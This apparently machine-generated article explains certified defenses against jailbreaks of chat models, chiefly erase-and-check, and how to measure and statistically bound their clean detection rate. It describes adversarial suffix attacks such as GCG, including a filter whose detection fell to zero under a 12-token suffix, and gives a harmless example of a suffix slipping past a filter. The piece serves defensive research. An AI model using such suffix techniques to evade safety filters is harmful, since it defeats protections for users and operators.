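# Safety certificates that rest on a measured clean rate: how much they guarantee and how to report them

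## What the guarantee proves and what it leaves to measurement

Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT to decline harmful requests, for instance a request for bomb-making instructions. A *jailbreak* is a change to the request that gets an answer anyway. One well-studied kind is the *adversarial suffix*, a string of seemingly random text that an attacker appends to the request. Software can search for such strings automatically. The best-known search method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, put its success rate at up to 84%, even against closed models such as GPT-3.5, with suffixes only 20 tokens long. (Tokens are the words and word fragments into which a language model splits text.)

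A common defense places a *safety filter*, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or not harmful, in front of the chat model. The filter is a learned model too, and suffixes work on it. Kumar and colleagues trained a small filter that caught every harmful prompt in their test set. When they attacked it with a version of GCG, adding twelve tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

Most defenses against such attacks are empirical, meaning that their designers run the attacks they know and count how many fail. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call these defenses best responses to particular attacks, which an attacker can defeat by finding one attack they don't stop. A *certified* defense comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated *threat model*, the set of changes the attacker may make.

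Some certified defenses are proved to perform at least as well under attack as they do without attack. This guarantee is exact but contains no number, so someone has to measure the defense's performance without attack, usually on a few hundred ordinary prompts. Such a guarantee is a *conditional certificate*, a proved guarantee whose numerical value depends on a measured quantity.

### Erase-and-check, one token at a time

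Erase-and-check, the defense that Kumar and colleagues proposed, works with any safety filter. Its simplest form, *suffix mode*, has one setting, the maximum erase length $d$. The procedure submits the whole prompt to the filter, then deletes tokens one at a time from the end and submits what remains after each deletion, stopping when the filter flags a text or $d$ tokens are gone. The verdict is "harmful" if the filter flags any text and "safe" if all $d+1$ texts pass.

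A household assistant with a secret to keep makes a harmless example. Suppose its filter flags any prompt that asks where the birthday presents are, and count each word as one token. The filter flags "Where are the presents hidden". A child adds two nonsense words, "walnut ferry", and the filter lets the longer text through. With $d = 3$, erase-and-check proceeds like this:

| Tokens erased | Text submitted to the filter | Filter's verdict |
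|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where are the presents hidden walnut ferry | not harmful |
| 1 | Where are the presents hidden walnut | not harmful |
| 2 | Where are the presents hidden | harmful, so the procedure stops |

The suffix got past the filter, but the attack failed because deleting two words recovered the original question. The procedure did not need to identify which words the attacker had added. If the child had added four words beginning with "walnut", three deletions would have left "Where are the presents hidden walnut" as the shortest text, and the filter would never have checked the original question on its own.

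Kumar and colleagues built two filters for their experiments. For the first, they instructed Llama 2, a general chat model that Meta released in 2023, to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", and they counted any reply without the words "not harmful" as a flag. For the second, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, as a classifier on examples of harmful and safe prompts. Both models are far out of date by the standards of late 2026, but the theorem does not depend on either of them.

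### The theorem and its proof

Write $F(x)=1$ if the filter flags the text $x$ and $F(x)=0$ if it does not, and write $EC(x)$ for the verdict of erase-and-check in the same way. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a distribution, or simply a list, of harmful prompts, and let $P+\alpha$ be the prompt $P$ followed by the suffix $\alpha$. Theorem 1 of Kumar and colleagues is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[EC(P+\alpha)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[F(P)]\qquad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ with }|\alpha|\le d.$$

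The right-hand side is the *clean rate*, $p$, the probability that the filter flags a harmful prompt with no adversarial addition. The left-hand side is the rate at which erase-and-check flags the same prompts under attack.

To prove the theorem, suppose an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of $k$ tokens to a prompt $P$, with $k\le d$. Deleting the last $k$ tokens recovers $P$, so $P$ is among the texts that erase-and-check would submit to the filter. If the filter is deterministic and flags $P$, erase-and-check returns "harmful", so $EC(P+\alpha)\ge F(P)$. If the filter answers at random, erase-and-check misses the attacked prompt only when every call returns "not harmful", including the call on $P$. The probability of this is at most the probability that the call on $P$ misses, whether or not the calls are independent. So erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt with at least the probability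 that the filter flags $P$. Averaging over $\mathcal{H}$ gives the theorem.

The inequality holds for each prompt, so the average cannot fall below $p$ even if the attacker has full knowledge of the filter and tailors a different suffix to every prompt.

With a deterministic filter, the guarantee is also all or nothing for each prompt. If the filter flags the clean prompt, the method will also flag that prompt with any suffix of up to $d$ tokens added. The theorem gives no protection when the filter misses the clean prompt, although some shortened version may still trigger a flag. Kumar and colleagues write that a 92% detection rate implies the method is ineffective the remaining 8% of the time. This slightly understates their method, because 92% is a floor and the true rate under attack may be higher.

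The proof has one fragile step, the claim that deleting tokens gives back exactly $P$. The theorem assumes that an attack joins one sequence of tokens onto another. But users type text, and the tokenizer can merge the first letters of a suffix with the last word of the prompt into a single token. Deleting whole tokens then cannot recover $P$. The theorem applies only to implementations that rule this out.

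The same proof covers two wider threat models if the procedure tries more deletions. In *insertion mode*, the attacker may place one contiguous block of up to $d$ tokens anywhere in the prompt, and the procedure deletes each possible block of up to $d$ tokens in turn. In *infusion mode*, the attacker may scatter up to $d$ tokens anywhere in the prompt, and the procedure deletes each subset of up to $d$ tokens in turn. In both modes, one of the shortened texts equals $P$, so the certified number is again $p$.

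The guarantee requires extra checks, and their number depends on the mode. For a 16-token harmful prompt, about the average length in the set that Kumar and colleagues used, with 4 adversarial tokens added and $d=4$, suffix mode needs at most 5 checks, insertion mode 75, and infusion mode 6,196. In infusion mode, the DistilBERT filter took 0.32 seconds per safe prompt with up to two erased tokens, 4.59 seconds with four, and 28.11 seconds with six, on one A100 graphics processor. The experiments with the Llama 2 filter stopped at three erased tokens because it was so slow.

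### From a measured rate to a guarantee

The theorem does not fix the value of $p$, so Kumar and colleagues measured it on AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. The Llama 2 filter's answers vary from call to call, and it flagged 92% of the 520 requests on average over 60,000 calls. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 prompts they had held back from its training. They report these rates as "certified accuracies" of 92% and 100%.

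The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ determines what the figures certify. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the published list of 120 test prompts, then 100% is a count, and the certificate holds for those prompts without any statistics. But people almost always want a certificate for a *target population*, such as all the harmful requests that a service will receive, and for that population the observed rate is only an estimate of $p$.

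The usual way to turn an estimate into a guarantee is to compute a *lower confidence bound*, a number $L$ calculated from the sample by a method that gives a value above the true rate $p$ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of repeated samples. The *failure probability* $\delta$ is set in advance, often at 0.05. Suppose a thousand teams each collect a fresh set of prompts from the same population, test the same filter and compute $L$ the same way. With $\delta=0.05$, on average no more than 50 of them will publish an $L$ that is too high, and no team can tell from its own data whether it is one of them. The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works over many samples, not the chance that $p$ exceeds one particular published $L$.

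The argument for a certified number then has two links. The theorem supplies

$$\text{attacked rate}\;\ge\;p,$$

with certainty. The test supplies

$$p\;\ge\;L\quad\text{except with probability at most }\delta.$$

Whenever the test's inequality holds, the theorem extends it to the attacked rate, so

$$\text{attacked rate}\;\ge\;L\quad\text{except with probability at most }\delta.$$

The failure probability is still $\delta$, because the theorem cannot fail inside its threat model and combining it with the test adds no new source of error. Any error in the estimate carries over to the certificate one for one, so if $L$ is three percentage points too high, the certificate may be up to three points too high. For samples of 520 and 120 prompts, $L$ at 95% confidence is roughly two to three points below the observed rate.

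The two links have to use the same $p$, so the filter, its settings and the population of prompts must be the same for both. The test also relies on *independent sampling*, which means that each test prompt is drawn separately from the target population and that earlier prompts don't help predict the next one. A list written in one sitting, with twenty rewordings of one request, does not meet that condition.

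Usually nobody can check the condition from the results. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which certifies error rates for image classifiers at 95% confidence, limits its guarantee to clean images from the same source as the calibration data and states that its experiments cannot verify the sampling assumption. *SafeRestore* (2026), which covers software that restores industrial images, assumes that the images are independent of each other and of the data used to build the system. It notes that an auditor could not confirm this, because the public records do not identify which wafers or production lots the images show. Certificates for language models rest on the same assumption, and reports of them should be equally open about whether it can be checked.

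### A certified rate by itself is cheap

A filter that flags every text has a clean rate of 100%. By Theorem 1, erase-and-check with this filter detects 100% of harmful prompts under attack, for every $d$ and in all three modes. The certificate is valid, but the system is useless because it never answers any prompt.

Cullen and colleagues criticize certified robustness in general with the same kind of example, a classifier that returns one class for every input. It is certified on every input but has low accuracy. The problem also occurs outside language models. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which studies filters that block hazardous actions by robots, proves a limit on missed hazards that does not depend on the quality of the underlying classifier. Bad training leaves that limit intact, but the filter then typically blocks more safe actions.

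Tests that contain only harmful prompts cannot show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found a model that refused 99% of both harmful and harmless prompts written in look-alike characters.

So a certified rate should be reported with the rate at which the whole procedure passes safe prompts, which no theorem covers. Kumar and colleagues reasonably chose to measure this rate rather than certify it, because a user has no motive to disguise a safe prompt as a harmful one. With the Llama 2 filter and $d=20$ in suffix mode, erase-and-check correctly labeled 97% of 520 safe prompts. With DistilBERT, it correctly labeled 98% of 120. At a 3% false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million safe prompts a day would turn away 30,000 of them.

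The figure tends to get worse as $d$ grows because one flag decides the verdict, which gives the filter $d+1$ chances to wrongly flag a safe prompt. The theorem relies on the same one-flag rule to certify suffixes of up to $d$ tokens. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same shortened texts, an adaptation of the older technique of randomized smoothing, and proved that the vote could never certify a suffix longer than $d/2$ tokens.

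If the filter wrongly flags any given safe text with probability $q$ and erase-and-check submits $m$ texts, the false-alarm rate is between $q$, if the mistakes always coincide, and $mq$, if they never do. If the mistakes are independent, the rate is $1-(1-q)^m$. With $q=0.1\%$, that would be about 2% for the 21 checks of suffix mode at $d=20$, about 7% for 75 checks, and over 99% for 6,196.

The measured rates are far better than that. For the Llama 2 filter in suffix mode, accuracy on safe prompts stayed above 97% for every erase length up to 30. Instructing Llama 2 to call short or incomplete requests "not harmful" probably helped. Accuracy dropped faster in insertion mode, where there are more texts to check, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at $d=12$ because both accuracy and running time had worsened.

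DistilBERT did better. In insertion mode, it passed all 120 safe prompts with no erasure and 118 (98.3%) at erase lengths of 10, 20 and 30. In infusion mode, it lost no safe prompts with up to four tokens erased, even though that setting produces 1,471 versions of a 14-token prompt, which is about the average length in the safe set. Its training data included shortened versions of safe prompts, labeled safe. This is a good remedy and doesn't affect the theorem, which holds for any filter. It may lower $p$ if the filter also learns to pass short harmful prompts, but the clean test will then show the drop.

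The safe prompts may have been too easy to test the filter well. Kumar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for lists of safe and useful prompts, and received requests that few filters would flag, such as one to describe the life of Marie Curie. Filters have more trouble with harmless prompts that look harmful. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a programmer asking how to "kill" a process. The filter in that paper wrongly flagged 4.80% of such prompts.

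*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows how much the choice matters. Two of the defenses it tested refused under 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. But on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, they raised the refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points over the undefended model. A figure of 97% on encyclopedia questions could hide a similar gap.

Outside tests differ on how much erase-and-check reduces performance on harmless requests. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, tested it on two benchmarks of harmless instructions. With Vicuna, an open chat model, scores fell from 46.8 to 22.9 and from 86.9 to 62.8. With GPT-3.5, they fell less, from 60.8 to 48.1 and from 92.7 to 81.8. Ji and colleagues attribute the losses to high false-positive rates. Lin, Niu and colleagues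 (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, make the same criticism, citing Ji and colleagues. But *JailbreakBench* (2024), which ran erase-and-check at $d=20$ with a purpose-built filter called Llama Guard, found no substantial rise in refusals on 100 benign requests for any of the defenses it tested.

The JailbreakBench result is the weaker evidence. It comes from a check that the paper calls simple, and one of the two chat models tested already refused more than 60% of the benign requests without a defense, which left less room for a filter to add refusals. The results need not conflict, though, because a false-alarm rate applies only to one filter on one set of prompts, and these tests used different prompts and measures.

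*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 recent filters and found very different trade-offs between missed harm and false alarms. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 benign prompts (1.83%) when it checked each prompt once. If shortened texts trigger it as often as whole ones, its false-alarm rate under erase-and-check with 21 checks could be anywhere from 1.83% to 38%, and only a test of the whole procedure would show where in that range it falls.

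*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) handles a related problem well by reporting, for stacks of different safeguards, the share of benign prompts that at least one safeguard refuses, next to the share expected if they refused independently. Some later certified defenses also report benign performance as well as the guarantee. For example, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.1% benign utility.

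### Does the theorem only move the problem?

Theorem 1 gives no reason to think the filter recognizes harm. If the filter catches 60% of harmful prompts, the certificate guarantees only 60% detection, and no choice of $d$ will raise that figure. The hard part is telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the theorem does not make that easier. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the efficacy of their methods depends on the classifier.

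Cullen and colleagues make a broader version of this complaint. A certificate of robustness shows that small changes to the input will not change a prediction, but not that the prediction is correct. They worry that the word "guarantee" leads users to drop other precautions, and they call the likely result security theater.

The certificate still depends on a measurement, but the clean rate is easier to measure than the attacked rate. Measuring the attacked rate directly would require finding the worst suffix for each prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of length 20. No search can cover them all, so a failed search doesn't rule out a successful attack. The clean rate is an ordinary proportion, which anyone with a representative sample of harmful prompts can estimate without running an attack, and better search methods won't change it. *Is Certifying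 $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) makes the same case for image classifiers, presenting certification as a way out of the cycle of new attacks and new defenses.

The DistilBERT filter shows how much the theorem contributes. On its own, the filter caught every test prompt before the attack and none after GCG added a 12-token suffix. Inside erase-and-check with $d$ of at least 12, the same filter provably keeps its full clean rate against such suffixes, however they are chosen. The certificate requires checking every shortened text. Kumar and colleagues also tried a faster variant that checks a random 30% of them. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no certificate because the texts it skips may include $P$.

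Other conditional certificates depend on a quantity that is harder to measure. The method of Lin and colleagues makes several randomly altered copies of a prompt and refuses if most of them lead to a refusal. Their theorem requires the refusal rate on a single copy to exceed one half by a margin that shrinks as the number of copies grows. With 10 copies, that rate must be at least 0.89 for the whole defense to succeed 95% of the time. But the copies are made from the *attacked* prompt, so the rate depends on the attack, and a value measured against GCG gives no guarantee against a later attack.

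Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, extend certification from single prompts, the only case erase-and-check covers, to whole conversations. One of their bounds for a conversation of $k$ turns is $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is a probability of staying safe through one turn that must hold against any permitted attacker. In their experiments they estimate $\beta$ by sampling attacks, but the sample may not include the worst one. Errors in the estimate also compound over turns. If $\beta$ were estimated at 0.95 but was really 0.93, the twenty-turn bound would be reported as 0.36 when it should be 0.23.

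## Choosing the test prompts and counting how many are independent

Anyone building a certificate first has to decide whether the clean rate is a count for the listed test prompts or an estimate for a wider population, because the two require different statistics.

### What the clean rate is a rate of

The narrowest target population is the dataset itself, and one run of a deterministic filter on it gives its exact clean rate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the dataset itself *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

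A score on a complete dataset needs no confidence interval if the claim is only about that dataset, because nobody sampled the prompts. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, explains that a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems, so the differences between problems are not sampling noise. For example, a filter that always catches 260 of 520 prompts and always misses the other 260 scores 50% on every run, yet the usual formula for a sampled proportion would give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

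A certificate for a fixed list of prompts can be useful. A company that must block 200 particular requests could prove that no suffix of up to $d$ tokens gets any of them past erase-and-check, and duplicates in the list would not weaken the proof. But the proof would not cover a rewording that is not on the list.

The objection fails once the certificate covers harmful prompts in general. Ye cites a test of code-writing models, with several runs per problem, in which the usual interval was about twice the correct width for the fixed problems and about half the correct width for new ones.

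A certificate for a working service needs a sample of the harmful requests that the service receives. In principle, the operator draws prompts at random from its logs, has people label them, and keeps the harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, collecting 500 of them means labeling about 500,000 prompts. Using the safety filter to pick out candidates would reduce the labeling, but the test set would then contain only prompts that the filter already flags, and the clean rate would be 100% no matter how many harmful requests the filter misses. Searching the logs with keywords or a different filter causes a milder version of the same problem.

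Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, instead define the population of test prompts with a program. Lumos is a programming language for describing how to generate these prompts. The programmer supplies a graph whose nodes hold pieces of content, and rules for drawing a random part of the graph and turning it into text. In one example, the nodes are questions that invite harmful answers, and edges join questions with related meanings. A random path through the graph gives the sequence of questions for one conversation.

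Each run of the program makes a new draw by the same rules, so the samples are independent by construction. The remaining steps are to count the acceptable responses and compute a confidence interval. Using one such program, Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information.

Independent draws can still look alike. A program with ten templates will soon use one of them twice, but this does not invalidate the interval, because the population contains the same repetition. The certificate covers only prompts the program can generate, so a valid 99% bound over ten templates does not extend to prompts outside them. However, anyone with the program can draw new prompts from the same population and repeat the test.

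### AdvBench as a sample

The 92% figure is based on 520 requests from AdvBench. The score can be exact for those prompts, but they are not a random sample of what people sent to a chat model. Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 for research on attacks, in the same paper as GCG. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) list its prompts as written by a language model, with an average length of 12 words. By their count, AdvBench covers 5 types of crime, while their own benchmark covers 76. More than 20 AdvBench prompts are about bombs, and some of those are nearly identical.

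An interval computed from AdvBench therefore describes the hypothetical population of prompts that the same process might have written. How closely those prompts resemble real misuse is unknown. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, by Kaur (2026) of the security firm APIsec, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and an attack benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use while still resembling real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that would settle the question.

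Golchin and Wetter (*Intent Laundering*, 2026) measured how similar the prompts in AdvBench are to one another. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For every pair of prompts, they computed the cosine similarity, which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. They counted a prompt as unique only if its similarity to every other prompt was below a set threshold.

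At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Over 45% of AdvBench prompts were nearly identical to another prompt at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% still were at 0.99.

The 11% figure counts only the prompts with no match among the other 519. Each group of duplicates also contributes a request, so AdvBench holds more than 57 different requests. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt per group at a similarity threshold of 0.9, 207 of the 520 remained. They acknowledge that there is no accepted threshold. Many AdvBench prompts also begin with the same words, which can raise all the similarity scores, though Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model to limit this.

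A confidence bound depends on whether the filter's *mistakes* occur together, and textual similarity is only a rough guide to that. Suppose the household assistant's filter has learned to flag only prompts that contain the word "presents". It flags "Where are the presents hidden" and misses "Where are the gifts hidden", so two nearly identical texts get opposite verdicts. It also misses "What is in the locked cupboard" and "Which shop did the parcel come from", which share few words, because neither contains "presents". We can measure how strongly the mistakes go together only from the filter's verdicts.

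### Effective sample size

Suppose a test has $n$ prompts in *clusters* of $m$, where a cluster is a group of related prompts, such as rewordings of one request. Score each prompt 1 if the filter flags it and 0 if not, so that each score has variance $\sigma^2=p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two scores in the same cluster, and let scores in different clusters be independent. The sum of the scores in one cluster has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so its variance is

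$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2=m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Adding up the $n/m$ clusters and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the observed clean rate $\hat p$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

A sample of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent prompts would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent prompts that would carry as much information:

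$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $n=520$, $m=4$ and $\rho=0.5$, the denominator is 2.5 and the effective sample size is 208. For a filter that misses 8% of prompts, a correlation of 0.5 means that after it misses one prompt in a cluster, it has a 54% chance ($0.08+0.92\rho$) of missing any other given prompt in that cluster. The table shows the effect of $\rho$ for this filter on 520 prompts in clusters of four.

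| $\rho$ | Chance of missing another prompt in the cluster after one miss | Effective sample size | Standard error of the clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 520 | 1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 17% | 400 | 1.4 points |
| 0.25 | 31% | 297 | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 54% | 208 | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 100% | 130 | 2.4 points |

Adding more rewordings to existing clusters hardly increases the effective sample size. With $\rho=0.5$, expanding each of the 130 clusters from four prompts to eight adds 520 prompts but raises the effective sample size only from 208 to 231. Using those 520 prompts for 130 new clusters of four would raise it to 416.

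Clusters are rarely equal in size, and a few large ones cause most of the reduction in effective sample size. Kaur puts the mean cluster size into the formula, which overstates the effective sample size when cluster sizes vary. The correct $m$ is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by $n$. For example, if 20 of the 520 prompts reword one request and the other 500 are unrelated, the mean cluster size is 1.04. With $\rho=0.5$, using that mean gives an effective sample size of 510, but the correct value is 381.

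Measured correlations vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a $\rho$ of 0.74 among mathematics problems made from one template by changing the details, but 0.037 among programming tasks from one software project. For 100 mathematics problems from 10 templates, the formula gives an effective sample size of 13. Across repeated draws of such a test, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. These benchmarks test problem solving, so the correlation for a safety filter on reworded requests has to be measured separately.

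Clustering especially weakens the evidence from a perfect score. A filter with a true clean rate of 97% would flag all of 120 independent prompts with probability $0.97^{120}$, or 2.6%. If the prompts came in 30 clusters of four, and the filter always caught or missed a whole cluster, the probability would be $0.97^{30}$, or 40%. So a score of 120 out of 120 is strong evidence against a true rate of 97% if the prompts are independent, but weak evidence if they are clustered this way.

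### Estimating the correlation, or avoiding it

An evaluator can estimate $\rho$ from the misses. The clusters have to be fixed before the filter runs, by source or by the request that the prompts share. Suppose the filter then misses 42 of 520 prompts (8.1%) in clusters of four. Each missed prompt has three cluster-mates, which makes 126 in all, counting a prompt once for each miss it accompanies. If the filter missed 68 of these (54%), then

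$$\hat\rho=\frac{0.540-0.081}{1-0.081}\approx 0.5.$$

Qiu estimates $\rho$ with analysis of variance, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. Any estimate of $\rho$ is poor when there are few misses and impossible when there are none. Using another filter's $\rho$ is risky, since Qiu found values from about 0.007 to 0.073 among systems that attempted the same programming tasks. For a filter with no misses, the cautious choice is to set $\rho=1$, which means counting clusters instead of prompts.

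Grouping prompts by topic can produce a misleading correlation. Qiu sorted mathematics problems by subject and difficulty and found a $\rho$ of 0.40, although the problems had no known common source. The correlation arose because the mix of subjects and levels changed between draws, and the excess error disappeared when every draw had the same mix. Harmful prompts sorted into topics such as fraud and weapons could show the same pattern. If the target population has a known mix of topics, the evaluator should sample each topic in that proportion and then look for clusters within topics.

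Two common methods account for clusters without a separate estimate of $\rho$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*. For every pair of scores in the same cluster, these add the product of the two scores' deviations from the mean to the usual variance. If two related prompts both score below average, that product is positive and the standard error grows. The other method, the *cluster bootstrap*, draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It then recomputes the clean rate, and repeats the process thousands of times to measure how much the rate varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) provides this method.

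Both need many clusters. In Qiu's mathematics tests, nominal 95% intervals from a cluster bootstrap contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with 10. In the programming tests, coverage fell to 53% with two software projects and to zero with one. The bootstrap also fails for a filter with no misses, because every resample scores 100% and the interval has no width.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\hat\rho}$. For single-attempt scores, this restored coverage on the clustered tests to between 93% and 98%. Kaur warns against putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into an exact binomial interval, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each cluster has its own detection rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025)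 simulated clustered questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and found that only a Bayesian version of such a model had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

The simplest solution is to keep one prompt per cluster. If the clusters are independent of each other, the remaining prompts are too, and exact binomial methods apply without adjustment. In the example with $\rho=0.5$, this reduces the effective sample size from 208 to 130, a modest loss given that the calculation no longer depends on $\rho$. The evaluator should choose which prompt to keep from each cluster at random, before running the filter.

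Golchin and Wetter's 207 remaining prompts are a reasonable starting point for AdvBench. (The count is close to 208 by coincidence, since it depends on a text-similarity threshold and the 208 depends on an assumed correlation.) Some clustering may remain, because removing near-identical texts does not remove differently worded prompts that the filter misses for the same reason. Deduplication also changes the population, because each request counts once, however often people send it. This loses nothing for AdvBench, since its repetitions do not reflect real frequencies. In a sample of real traffic, each surviving prompt would need a weight equal to its cluster's share.

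### Wrong labels and imperfect judges

The calculations so far assume that every prompt labeled harmful is harmful. If a share $w$ of them are actually harmless and the filter flags those at rate $f$, the observed rate is $(1-w)p+wf$, where $p$ is the true clean rate. With an observed rate of 92% and $w=5\%$, the true clean rate lies between 91.6%, if the filter flags every mislabeled prompt, and 96.8%, if it flags none.

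Mislabeled prompts therefore usually make a certificate too weak. They make it too strong only when the filter flags them more often than it flags truly harmful prompts, which could happen if the mislabeled prompts are full of alarming words.

Rereading only the prompts the filter missed, and dropping those that look harmless, can raise the filter's score but never lower it. Reviewers should instead check all the prompts, or a random sample of them, without seeing the filter's verdicts.

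Erase-and-check needs no further scoring because the filter's verdict is the outcome, but other defenses do need it. For example, the method of Lin and colleagues takes a vote over altered copies of a prompt and succeeds when the chat model refuses, so evaluators have to decide which responses are refusals. They often use another language model, the *judge*, to do this, and it makes mistakes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for these mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Applied to safety, let $\theta$ be the true share of safe responses. The judge's *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the probability that it passes a safe response, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the probability that it catches an unsafe one. The judge passes a share $\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ of all responses. If $\hat p$ is now the share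 that it passed in the test, solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 92% of 520 responses. People label a separate calibration set to measure its error rates. The judge passes 198 of 200 safe responses, so $q_1=0.99$, and catches 70 of 100 unsafe ones, so $q_0=0.70$. The corrected rate is $0.62/0.69$, or 89.9%. The raw score is about two points too high because the judge passes 30% of the unsafe responses.

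The correction also adds uncertainty. With $m_0$ unsafe and $m_1$ safe responses in the calibration set, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance

$$\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)/m_0+\hat\theta^2\,q_1(1-q_1)/m_1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

In the example, the raw score has a standard error of 1.2 points. Dividing by 0.69 raises it to 1.7, and the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates raises it further to 2.1. If the 520 prompts provide only as much information as 208 independent ones, the standard error becomes 3.0.

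A certificate needs only a lower bound on the true rate, which is simpler to calculate. The corrected rate is lowest when $q_1=1$, so the true rate is at least $(p+q_0-1)/q_0$, where $p$ is the judge's long-run pass rate. The evaluator can substitute lower confidence bounds for $p$ and $q_0$, dividing the failure probability $\delta$ between them. This requires human labels only for unsafe responses. With the observed values, the expression gives 88.6%. But catching 70 of 100 unsafe responses is compatible with a true specificity of 0.62, which would lower the result to 87.1% even before allowing for error in $p$.

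The denominator of the correction, $J=q_0+q_1-1$, measures how informative a judge's verdicts are, from 0 if they are unrelated to the truth to 1 if they are always correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $J$ for two judges that graded answers to exam questions and found values from 0.09 to 0.67. At 0.09, the correction multiplies any error in the raw score by about 11, and no reasonable sample size would give a useful bound.

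Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the calibration and test sets contain different mixes of responses, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a response is truly good or bad. That condition can fail badly. Fiedler found that, on biology questions, the same judge had a $J$ of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's.

Exam grading differs from spotting unsafe responses, but the same risk applies to a defended chat model because its responses to altered prompts may be garbled or only partial refusals. The human-labeled responses should therefore come from the defended system, not from the undefended model or an earlier study that used the same judge.

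## Computing a lower bound from a few hundred prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests $n$ independent prompts from the target population and the filter flags $X$ of them, so the observed clean rate is $\hat p=X/n$. The certificate needs a lower confidence bound $L$ on the true clean rate $p$, with failure probability $\delta$. If the prompts come in clusters, the evaluator keeps one from each, and $n$ is the number of clusters.

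Most textbooks and software give a two-sided interval, with both a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit is no use in a certificate because the attacked rate is at least $p$, so evidence that $p$ is below 94% does not show that the attacked rate is below 94%. A two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% chance of error between the two ends, so its lower end is a 97.5% bound. A one-sided 95% bound allows the whole 5% for the only error that can make a certificate false, which is setting the lower limit above $p$.

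### Perfect scores

The bound is easiest to derive when the filter misses nothing. A filter with clean rate $p$ flags $n$ independent prompts in a row with probability $p^n$. For 120 prompts, this probability is 0.2% if $p$ is 95%, 2.6% if $p$ is 97% and 8.9% if $p$ is 98%. So a perfect score is strong evidence against a rate of 95% and weak evidence against 98%. The bound is the rate at which the probability equals $\delta$:

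$$L^n=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\delta^{1/n}.$$

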